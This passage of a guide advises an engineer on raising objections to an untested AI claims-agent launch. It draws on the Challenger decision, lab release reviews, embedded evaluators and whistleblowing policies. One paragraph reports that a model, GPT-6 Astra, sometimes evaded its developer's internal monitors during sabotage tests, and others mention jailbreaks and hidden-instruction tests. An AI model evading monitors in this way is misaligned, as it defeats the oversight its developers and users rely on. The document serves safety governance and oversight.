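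The team soon ran short of people and equipment. Ebeling began a report on 1 October with the word "HELP!" Three days later, Boisjoly complained in another report that a purchase request had to pass through six to eight people before anyone placed an order. That complaint was specific and useful, but he also wrote about resenting weekend work and ended by guessing that senior managers felt "the customer be damned". He never received a reply. His tone may not have been the reason, since a manager had already turned down the team's request for more staff.

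The problem also disappeared from NASA's list of open problems. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close it, although nobody had fixed the joints. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, said he did it "because I was asked to do it." NASA staff then marked the problem as closed, by mistake according to two NASA managers, and it didn't come up as an open problem at Challenger's readiness review. Before launch, Lowe should check that the tracker still lists his tests as missing.

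### The call on the eve of launch

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They raised their concerns with NASA in a first call that evening, but two NASA managers on the call understood them differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. Stanley Reinartz, who ran the shuttle project at NASA's Marshall centre, heard only "some questions and issues" and didn't report them to the next level of management. A short message confirming what Thiokol had recommended might have prevented the misunderstanding.

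A second call began at about 8:45 p.m. The engineers had had less than an hour to prepare 14 charts for it. Lund presented their recommendation, which was not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest on any earlier flight. The engineers expected about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning.

The Presidential Commission heard testimony about the call from both sides. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, thought the data was inconclusive. He objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch because it might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

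The NASA managers had reason to question the data. Gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, and the engineers had chosen 53°F because it was the limit of their experience, not because tests had shown that the joints failed below it. NASA officials said afterwards that the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. During the call they asked Boisjoly several times to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data since October.

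Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Arnie Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from earlier flights. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly writes that he "felt totally helpless" and stopped arguing. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch, without asking the engineers.

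Lund later told the Presidential Commission how he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night its staff found themselves trying to show that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Under the usual rule, inconclusive evidence would have been a reason to wait. But Allan McDonald of Thiokol told the Commission that when the managers came back on the line, they said the evidence about temperature was inconclusive and they therefore recommended a launch.

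Birch could put Lowe in the same position by asking him to prove that the claims agent will leak records. Lowe can't prove that, but 600 clean runs don't prove the agent won't leak them either. He should instead ask what evidence the company required before launch and whether it has that evidence.

Before the call ended, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly and Thompson had made their final arguments while the line was muted, so NASA hadn't heard them. Reinartz took the silence for agreement, and the next morning he told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that the two sides had settled the matter. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports three studies by Morrison, See and Pan in which feeling powerless played a key role in employees' silence, and Boisjoly's account fits that finding.

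Lucas also saw a fax that Thiokol had sent after the call, at Hardy's request. In it, Thiokol stated that the O-rings would be 20°F colder than on any earlier flight and that colder O-rings would be harder and slower to seal, then recommended launching. The engineers' charts advising against the launch reached only the people on the call. Four more senior officials, including the launch director, told the Commission they had never heard about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

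The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging, against the views of their engineers, to please a major customer. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy said anyone on the call had been free to speak. Even if both were right, the people who made the final decision never saw the objection. The NRC guards against this by sending a formal objection up with the document it concerns. Lowe should ask Birch to attach his note to whatever she sends the people who approve the launch.

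### Whether a written record protects its author

Boisjoly's written records did protect his account of events, which would otherwise have been largely his word against his managers'. He gave his memos and reports to two members of the Commission at a closed meeting. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he writes that these documents countered attempts by managers at Thiokol and NASA to discredit the engineers' testimony. He also had a notebook entry from the night of the call, hoping that the launch would not end in catastrophe.

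Boisjoly's papers did not protect his career. By his account, a Thiokol president scolded him for "airing the company's dirty laundry", and the company kept him away from NASA and the main work of redesigning the joints. He went on sick leave in July 1986 and never returned. He was describing his own dispute, so Thiokol's managers might have told it differently.

But the treatment he describes began after he gave evidence to the Commission, not after he wrote to Lund in July 1985. His case is therefore better evidence of the risk of contradicting an employer in front of investigators than of the risk of writing an internal memo.

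Other evidence also suggests that a written objection can single out its author. The managers Burris studied thought less of people who challenged them, and a memo is harder to forget than a remark. The NRC's rules forbid reprisals, but it also commissioned a study of reprisals against its own staff in 2018. Taking this risk doesn't always achieve much, either. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of how US government agencies handle dissent, found few public cases in which a formal objection had led to change. Cases settled quietly may never become public, so the true record could be better.

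An engineer who objects only in conversation can annoy the manager as much as one who objects in writing, but has no record of the objection. Writing is worth the extra risk to the engineer when the harm would be severe or hard to undo, such as a leak of medical records. A written objection protects the engineer mainly by providing evidence of who knew what and when, and the engineer's legal position depends on local law and on what the note reports. For a small gap in testing, an entry in the issue tracker is enough.

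A company can also make objections less personal by routinely listing every unfinished test in its release record. Lowe would then be filling in the same form as everyone else, and Birch would have less reason to take it as an accusation.

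## Using the safety team's sign-off and the release review

An engineer whose manager has ignored an objection or answered it poorly can use the release review to get a better answer. A manager can turn down an objection in private, but in a review other people see the same facts and have to record a decision under their own names.

### What happens in a review

The project team first submits its evidence: the exact version it wants to release, the result of every planned test, the safeguards, the unresolved problems and the plan for switching the system off. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

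The reviewers then question the team. They can insist on a missing test, but only if they know the team planned it.

The reviewers may approve the release, approve it with conditions or refuse it. If they refuse, the team goes back to work, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

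Approval with conditions is the usual way to release a system with a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, gives an example. When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, but extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools. Outsiders can see the weakness and the measure intended to contain it, but not who accepted the remaining risk.

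Someone more senior can usually overrule the reviewers. Before the meeting, the engineer should find out who that is and whether they have to give written reasons.

### Who can block a release at three laboratories

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists conditions for halting deployment among the elements the frameworks share, but the companies differ in who decides whether those conditions apply.

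At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only advises the company's leadership. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The power to block a release against the executives' wishes therefore lies with the directors.

OpenAI now requires safety reviews between stages, and these cover both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, so an engineer shouldn't assume that it has.

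The evidence should also change from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model in a sandbox and monitoring it. Staff use the model outside the sandbox in their daily work, so at that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on filters that block dangerous requests. A strong test of the sandbox is therefore good evidence for the research stage but little evidence that staff should have the model. Before public release, the company also looks again at the alerts its monitors raised during staff use, and an engineer can ask whether the reviewers have seen them.

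For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced a "blocking" evaluation of the model's behaviour before internal use. A required test like this can stop a release even if nobody on the safety team has a veto, as long as managers can't waive it. These rules may soon change again, since OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

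Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), internal experts draft a risk report and other staff check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and what the company may deploy. The procedure has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

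Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

The staff's criticisms go with the report to the chief executive and the officer, and then to the board and the trust, so an engineer's list of missing tests can reach the directors without the manager having to forward it. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with every release. A new model gets its own analysis only in certain cases, such as when it is significantly more capable than the models already covered, so the engineer may have to ask the officer which analysis covers the release. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so a chatbot that gives bad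 medical advice would come under other rules.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under the 2025 versions, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case that a company governance body finds adequate before general release. The February 2025 version gives the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of bodies that review the company's response when a model approaches such a level. These councils can withhold approval, but the people who run the tests can do so only if they sit on one.

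| Company | Who decides | Can the safety team block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | No, it advises |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer shares the decision, and other safety staff advise |
| Google DeepMind | A company governance body | Only through members of that body |

There is a reasonable case for keeping safety teams advisory. A reviewer who is blamed for every accident but gets no credit for a useful product will tend to refuse releases too often, and somebody has to weigh the risk of accidents against the product's usefulness. But the executives who weigh them also feel the pressure from competitors most directly. An advisory team has much more influence if leaders must respond to its advice in writing and the directors see the advice and the response.

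### What an engineer can do at the review

If nobody has scheduled a review, the engineer should ask for one and propose a date early enough that a refusal could still affect the release, since a review on the morning of the launch is mostly a formality. The reviewers should get the list of missing tests at least a day in advance. It should come directly from the engineer if the company's rules allow it, because a summary by the project lead may be accurate and still leave out the hidden-instruction test.

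The engineer may also have to sign a form that both confirms the test results and approves the release. The engineer can check whether the results are correct, but the decision to release usually belongs to someone else, so the engineer should make sure that signing for the results doesn't also approve the release.

Suppose that it is noon on Monday 8 June and Birch asks Lowe to tick a box marked "testing complete" on the insurer's launch ticket. The team has now finished 1,800 of the 3,000 simulated claims, with no harmful actions, and the agent passed all 200 repeats of the hidden-instruction test over the weekend. Lowe should leave the box empty, because the statement is false, and write this underneath:

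> The attached results are correct for version 14 as of noon on 8 June. Testing is not complete. We still have to run 1,200 simulated claims and three rounds of red-teaming, and one jailbreak is open. Nobody has tested voice calls, which are switched off for this launch. I am confirming the results, not approving the release.
>
> Ian Lowe

This is a sign-off with written exceptions. It lets Birch continue the launch process, and nobody who reads the ticket later can think that Lowe called the testing finished. He should also include the good result from the hidden-instruction test without overstating it. By the rule of three, 200 runs without a successful attack still allow a success rate of up to 1.5% at 95% confidence.

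If the software won't accept an empty box, Lowe can attach the note to the ticket and ask the ticket's owner to record the status as "incomplete". He shouldn't tick the box and explain in an email, because the people who approve the launch may see only the tick.

### Getting a written risk acceptance

If the company decides to go ahead despite a serious gap, the engineer should ask for a risk acceptance from someone who has the power to stop the launch and who will answer for any harm. At the insurer, that is probably the chief operating officer. Birch can't sensibly accept the risk of leaked medical records for the whole company, and Lowe certainly can't.

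The document can be short:

> **Release:** claims agent, version 14, all customers, Tuesday 9 June
>
> **Gaps:** By launch, 800 of 3,000 simulated claims and three of five red-team rounds will be missing. One jailbreak is open.
>
> **Possible harm:** Even if the remaining runs before launch are clean, we can't rule out about 270 harmful actions a day, including wrong payments. Fraudsters could use the jailbreak to prepare false claims.
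>
> **Reason for going ahead:** Customers are waiting three weeks for claims that the agent can settle in minutes.
>
> **Conditions:** Voice calls stay off. A person approves every payment above £500. Anna Reeve finishes the simulated claims by Thursday and switches the agent off if any run ends in a harmful action.
>
> **Expires:** Thursday 11 June, 5 p.m.
>
> **Accepted by:** Martin Cole, chief operating officer, Monday 8 June

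The expiry date matters because temporary exceptions tend to become permanent. If the tests aren't finished by Thursday, Cole has to look at the risk again and either renew his acceptance or stop the agent.

Asking someone to sign for the risk often helps even if nobody signs. A manager who was happy to say "it'll be fine" may ask more questions before signing a form, and may decide that a staged release is less trouble. But managers can also get used to signing. If the same executive accepts every risk, the form has become part of the launch routine, and the engineer should ask how many earlier acceptances led to a finished test.

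A signed acceptance doesn't make the system safer or an unlawful release lawful. For a small, reversible gap, a line in the ticket is enough.

### What to set up without a safety team

The insurer has no safety team, so Lowe may have to suggest a review. It can be a 45-minute meeting, but the company should first agree on who decides whether to release, who checks the evidence and who can switch the system off after release. Someone outside the project should check the evidence. A security officer or an experienced claims handler could do it, since much of the job is asking what happens to a customer when the agent gets something wrong.

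The company should also decide what triggers a review. The triggers should include any first use with real customers, even in a pilot, and any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the data it can reach. "Every major release" is too vague a rule. The model's supplier may change it even when the insurer changes nothing, so somebody needs to watch for that too.

The decision could follow a sample framework published by METR (2025), in which a company compares the results of its risk assessment with risk levels it has already defined, then checks whether its safeguards are strong enough for that level. METR wrote the sample for developers of advanced models, but the insurer could reduce it to a page. An engineering manager might approve changes that could at worst cause a correctable mistake in a record. Anything that can issue payments would also need approval from the head of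 claims, and anything that could leak medical details would need approval from the chief operating officer and the data protection officer.

The levels are there to keep this from slowing down every small fix, which Birch may worry about. It would if each fix needed the chief operating officer, but most changes would need only one extra person to read a short form.

### How reviews fail

A review can follow every step and still approve a system that nobody has properly tested. The most common sign is that the version tested doesn't match the version being released. The insurer's hidden-instruction test had this problem on 5 June. The engineer can compare the version used in each test with the version on the launch ticket, and check whether anyone changed the agent's instructions or tools after the test.

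Testing more than one version is good practice if the team reports each version's results separately. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. Early tests leave time to fix problems, and later tests show whether the fixes worked. If a summary combines results from different versions, a reviewer can't tell whether a clean result came from the model that customers will get.

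Exceptions fail when nobody is responsible for them. A note like "monitoring to follow" or "team to revisit after launch" may satisfy a tired reviewer, but nobody has committed to doing the work. Each exception needs a named person, a deadline and a consequence if the work isn't done. An engineer who has time for only one check before launch could find out how many exceptions from the previous release are still open.

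Another problem is a reviewer who reports to the head of product. The reviewer may be honest and still find it hard to delay a launch on which the boss's bonus depends. An engineer can check for this on the organisation chart. A long run of unconditional approvals is a weaker sign, since the teams may have prepared well. Anthropic requires that the outside reviewers of its risk reports, and everyone above them in their own organisation, have no financial interest in Anthropic. An ordinary company can't expect that of its own staff, but it can choose a reviewer whose manager has no stake in the launch date.

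The last check is whether anyone has changed the standard since the tests began. Suppose the insurer's test plan allowed no open jailbreaks, but the launch form now allows one "of moderate severity". The new rule may be sensible, but if it appeared after the red team found a jailbreak, the reviewers should know who changed it and why. Comparing the dated test plan with the form will usually show whether the standard changed.

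Published frameworks change too. Anthropic released versions 3.0 to 3.4 of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a team could easily plan its tests under one version and release under another. Version 3.0 changed the policy substantially. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay as needed when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, and only for as long as it believes it has that lead.

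Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones could set the pace. That is a serious argument, but the change removes a fixed rule that an engineer could once cite. The company requires its board to approve changes to the policy and publishes a log of them, so a late change is easy to find. An engineer who thinks a release violates the current version should say so in the review, because breaching a published framework can also break the law.

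### The Bing test in India

These checks work only if the system reaches the reviewers. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such uses beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

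Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesman said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that an earlier version of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. After the newspaper published its article, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board hadn't reviewed them first.

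Microsoft's correction confirms that the test went ahead without the review, but Kokotajlo's account of what the board did afterwards is second-hand. The test was small, so fewer people were exposed, but they were members of the public using a model the board hadn't examined.

The same gap could exist at any company that shares a model with a partner or runs "experiments" on live traffic. If the rule covers a "release" and the team calls its plan a "test", everyone may honestly believe no review is needed. The engineer should ask whether anyone outside the project will receive the system's output. If so, an approval dated before the first user's session should be on file. When a partner runs the product, the contract should also name who checks that the approval exists.

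### Outside assessors and auditors

Since October 2026, engineers at two laboratories have also had outside evaluators working inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customers' data and confidential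 legal advice. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

An engineer there could therefore show METR the list of missing tests. METR assesses risks and publishes its findings but doesn't approve releases, so the engineer should still send the list to the review. The encouragement also doesn't mean that METR handles complaints, so it is best to give the team something it can check for itself, such as the location of a test log.

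OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), their access can include discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work under assessment. That isn't a general invitation for any employee to bring them a concern. An engineer who wants to do that should first ask the company in writing whether it is allowed.

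Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An engineer who only says "we skipped the test" therefore gives Apollo a lead that it may not be able to publish. If the engineer also points to evaluation records within Apollo's access, Apollo could verify the claim itself and publish it.

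Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another limit. Its team can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. The complete findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can raise disagreements about its access or redactions with the committee directly. A problem with an unreleased model could therefore reach the directors without becoming public. The published terms don't mention employees approaching Transluce on their own initiative.

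These pilots are also too short to cover every release. Transluce has six weeks from early December, and Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short but thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and voluntarily started valuable investigations.

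More outside evaluators may become involved. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, according to Mowshowitz, and Anthropic is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. The pledge alone doesn't give employees permission to share confidential material with an auditor. Once a company has appointed an auditor, its engineers should ask the legal or compliance team whether they may contact the auditor directly, what they may share and whether their manager will find out.

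## Taking the concern above the manager

An engineer who can't resolve a concern with the manager or at the release review can escalate it to someone with more authority than the person who first refused it. The most useful person to reach is one who can stop the launch and doesn't yet know about the missing tests.

### Choosing whom to tell

The manager's manager is usually the person to approach first. That person can often change a launch date quickly, and going up one level is ordinary enough that it needn't feel like an accusation. But the manager's manager may have chosen the date. Lowe should tell Birch before he goes to her boss, unless she has asked him to falsify a result or he has good reason to fear what she would do next.

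The safety lead will understand the evidence fastest, but at most companies that person only advises. The role may also have been reassigned since the engineer last checked. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes one such reorganisation and gives a reasonable argument for it: a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. After a change like this, an engineer needs to find out who now does the safety lead's job.

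Compliance staff check that the company follows the law and its own rules. If the launch would break a written test plan, a safety framework or a customer's contract, they are the right people to tell. They probably can't judge whether 600 test runs without a failure are enough, and they rarely control a launch.

The company's lawyers can often stop a release quickly, because few executives want to go ahead against written legal advice. But they represent the company, not the engineer. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies. That advice suits a case of fraud better than an unfinished test, since the insurer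 wants to avoid a leak of medical records as much as Lowe does. The law firm Debevoise warns employers in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that internal complaints about AI are becoming more likely and that companies also face claims for retaliation. Company lawyers therefore have their own reasons to take a clear report seriously.

An anonymous line is for people who fear the consequences of giving their name, and it is usually the slowest route. California law now requires large AI developers to offer one to some of their staff.

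A board committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the executives. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, its leadership briefs that committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The best reason to write to the directors is that they may have no other way to learn that a test is missing if the briefing doesn't mention it. They seldom meet and know few of the details, so the message has to be short.

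### How risky it is to report internally

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites two figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but people who had reported internally made up 95% of the retaliation cases. If the choice of channel didn't affect the risk of retaliation, the two percentages should be about equal. Taken at face value, they imply that people who reported internally were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC.

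The real difference is uncertain, because the two figures describe different groups of people. An employer also can't easily punish someone for a report it never hears about. And these people were reporting suspected breaches of financial law, which is more serious than asking for two more days of testing.

AIWI interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies for its *AI Companies* campaign and found that a large share didn't know about their employer's reporting system or didn't understand it. One former insider said managers were automatically notified when someone took the training on how to report. The interviews don't measure how common these problems are, but they are a good reason to read and save the company's reporting policy before there is anything to report.

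AIWI also recommends talking to an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious. With four days left, an engineer may have time for only one call, and the most useful questions are about the employment contract and which documents are safe to share.

### Named or anonymous, alone or with colleagues

The recipient can act faster on a signed report than on an anonymous one, because they can call the engineer and find out in a minute which version failed. A signed report is also better evidence later of who raised the problem.

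An anonymous report hides its author only if several people could have written it. Lowe has already sent Birch a signed note about 600 runs out of 3,000, so an anonymous report with those figures would point to him. Without them, it might be too vague for anyone to act on. He could instead give his name to compliance and ask them in writing not to pass it on without checking with him first. They may agree, but that is not a guarantee.

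Raising the concern together with colleagues makes it harder for a manager to treat it as one person's grievance. Two or three people are enough if each can vouch for a different test. They should agree on the facts first, and nobody should sign a claim they can't support.

Larger groups are better at influencing policy than at stopping a particular launch. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Collecting that many signatures takes time, and a leak becomes more likely as more people see the details.

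Even when several employees raise a concern, they may not get a response. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. A warning is harder to ignore if it asks a named person for a decision by a set time.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

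OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (current version published 12 January 2026) separates misconduct, such as breaking the law or a company policy, from "AI safety concerns". These include any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy's examples include failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, weak safeguards against known misuse, and "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes". An engineer whose manager wants to launch before red-teaming is finished can therefore report this without showing that anyone has broken a rule.

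OpenAI prefers staff to discuss such concerns through normal channels, but they can go to the Compliance team at any time. They can also use the Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts anonymous reports, and Compliance can ask follow-up questions through it without learning who made the report.

Compliance reviews the concern with people who know the subject. It checks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, Compliance can leave the decision as it is, even if the engineer still disagrees. Otherwise, it can take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

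A good report gives Compliance a specific claim to check. If an engineer writes only that "the launch is unsafe", Compliance may reply that the leadership has already considered the risk. It would be better to write, "The Safety Advisory Group approved this release without knowing that red-teaming had stopped after two of five rounds." If that turns out to be true, Compliance has an obvious reason to go back to the group.

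For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and, except in unusual circumstances, gives an update within 30 days. The part of the policy on AI safety concerns sets no deadline. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over, and OpenAI states that the process is "not considered a formal investigation in nature".

Some cases fit both categories, because misconduct includes intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. If a manager knowingly skips a test that those policies require, the engineer can also report it as misconduct and rely on the deadlines for misconduct reports. But the engineer needs to be sure that the policies require the test and that the manager skipped it intentionally, because accusing someone of misconduct is much more serious than reporting a missing test.

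OpenAI bans retaliation for reports made in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. The ban doesn't cover "honest feedback or performance management". This exception is likely to lead to disputes, such as when a manager gives an engineer a poor review a month after the report and says the two are unrelated.

AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the three-page previous version of the policy. In a preliminary assessment on 27 January 2026, it found that the new policy significantly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines. It was too generous about the deadlines, because it didn't mention that they apply only to misconduct.

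AIWI also found several gaps in the policy. It gives no right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. It doesn't make clear how independent Compliance is from the executives, or whether staff could enforce the ban on retaliation in court where the law doesn't already protect them. Only the European Union appendix requires OpenAI to get the consent of whoever raised the concern before revealing their identity beyond authorised staff. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down, but an engineer can't rely on that.

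### Reporting at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company released the reporting policy in December 2025, staff could report anonymously through an outside service, NAVEX. According to AIWI, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer.

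The officer also shares the decision on which models to deploy. The channel therefore works well for a breach the officer hasn't noticed, because the officer receives the report and can act on it immediately. It is much less suitable for challenging a release the officer has already approved. In that case, the engineer should ask for the report to go to the president.

Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. It told the Future of Life Institute, for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), that it had added reporting channels and an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. The informal route is useful when an engineer isn't sure whether the scaling policy requires the missing test. Other concerns come under a broader internal policy, which Anthropic hasn't published.

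Google, Meta and xAI hadn't published a full policy on reporting concerns by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting its evidence. Google's public code of conduct lists people to contact and bans retaliation. In the institute's late 2025 survey, Google said it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said staff can take the matter further if it misses those deadlines. Outsiders can't check this because the detailed policies are internal.

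Meta has a complaints policy that only its staff can read, and says it is also developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Those reports would go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk.

xAI's answers from late 2025 describe the weakest system of the three. It accepted anonymous reports but set no deadlines, and its policy explicitly covered only breaches of laws and regulations. Staff could go to their manager, the legal department, human resources or the authorities, but the list didn't include a board member. An engineer with an unfinished test might have to argue that launching would be illegal before the policy applied at all.

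The Future of Life Institute scored the policies out of 10 in 2026, giving Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The small differences at the top mean little. OpenAI, for example, got no points for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy provides for it.

### A timetable for a launch four days away

Suppose Birch had answered Lowe's note on the afternoon of Friday 5 June by saying that the full launch would go ahead on Tuesday whatever the tests showed.

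If the insurer had a hotline with the same deadlines that OpenAI sets for misconduct, the compliance team could meet every deadline without affecting the launch. If Lowe used the hotline that afternoon, he should get an acknowledgement by Tuesday, the day of the launch, and an update by 5 July. By then the agent would have handled about 5.2 million tasks. Even if testing had found no harmful actions before launch, the results couldn't rule out about 7,000 among those tasks.

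Lowe therefore needs to ask for a hold, a temporary order not to launch until a named person has looked at the evidence. A hold is easier to get than a cancellation, because the person who orders it doesn't have to decide that Lowe is right. He should send the request to someone who controls the launch:

> To: Grace Hall, head of engineering
> Copy: Helen Birch
> Subject: Hold on Tuesday's claims agent launch, decision needed by noon on Saturday
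>
> Please hold the full launch until 5 p.m. on Thursday 11 June, or start on Tuesday with 1% of tasks and staff checking each one.
>
> We haven't repeated the hidden-instruction test since fixing its three failures. If the fix hasn't worked, outsiders could obtain medical records. We're repeating the test this weekend, but Helen has decided to launch in full whatever it shows. I've attached my note and her reply.
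>
> If you can't make this decision, please tell me today who can.
>
> Ian Lowe

The rest of the timetable depends on the last moment someone can stop the launch. Here that is 5 p.m. on Monday, when the operations team schedules the launch.

| When | Whom Lowe tells | What he asks for | When he moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 4 p.m. | Birch, then Hall | A hold until Thursday, or a start with 1% of tasks | Hall refuses, or hasn't answered by noon on Saturday |
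| Saturday, noon | Compliance and the data protection officer | Support for the hold, and a way to reach Martin Cole, the chief operating officer | Straight away if the hidden-instruction test fails, otherwise on Monday morning |
| Sunday, 6 p.m. | Everyone he has told so far, and Cole by phone if the test has failed | A hold that evening if there are any failures | Cole can't be reached, or hasn't decided by Monday morning |
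| Monday, 9 a.m. | Cole | A hold or a signed risk acceptance by noon | No decision by noon |
| Monday, noon | The chief executive and, through the company secretary, the chair of the board's risk committee | A hold before 5 p.m. | No one is left to ask inside the company |
| Tuesday, before launch | The person running the launch | Confirmation of the hold, or else a start with 1% of tasks and someone ready to switch the agent off | |

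If the agent passes all 200 repeats of the hidden-instruction test, Lowe should immediately tell everyone, including Birch. He will no longer have his strongest reason for taking the concern higher, and it would be sensible to stop once he has a signed decision from Cole. The later steps are for harms that are severe or hard to undo.

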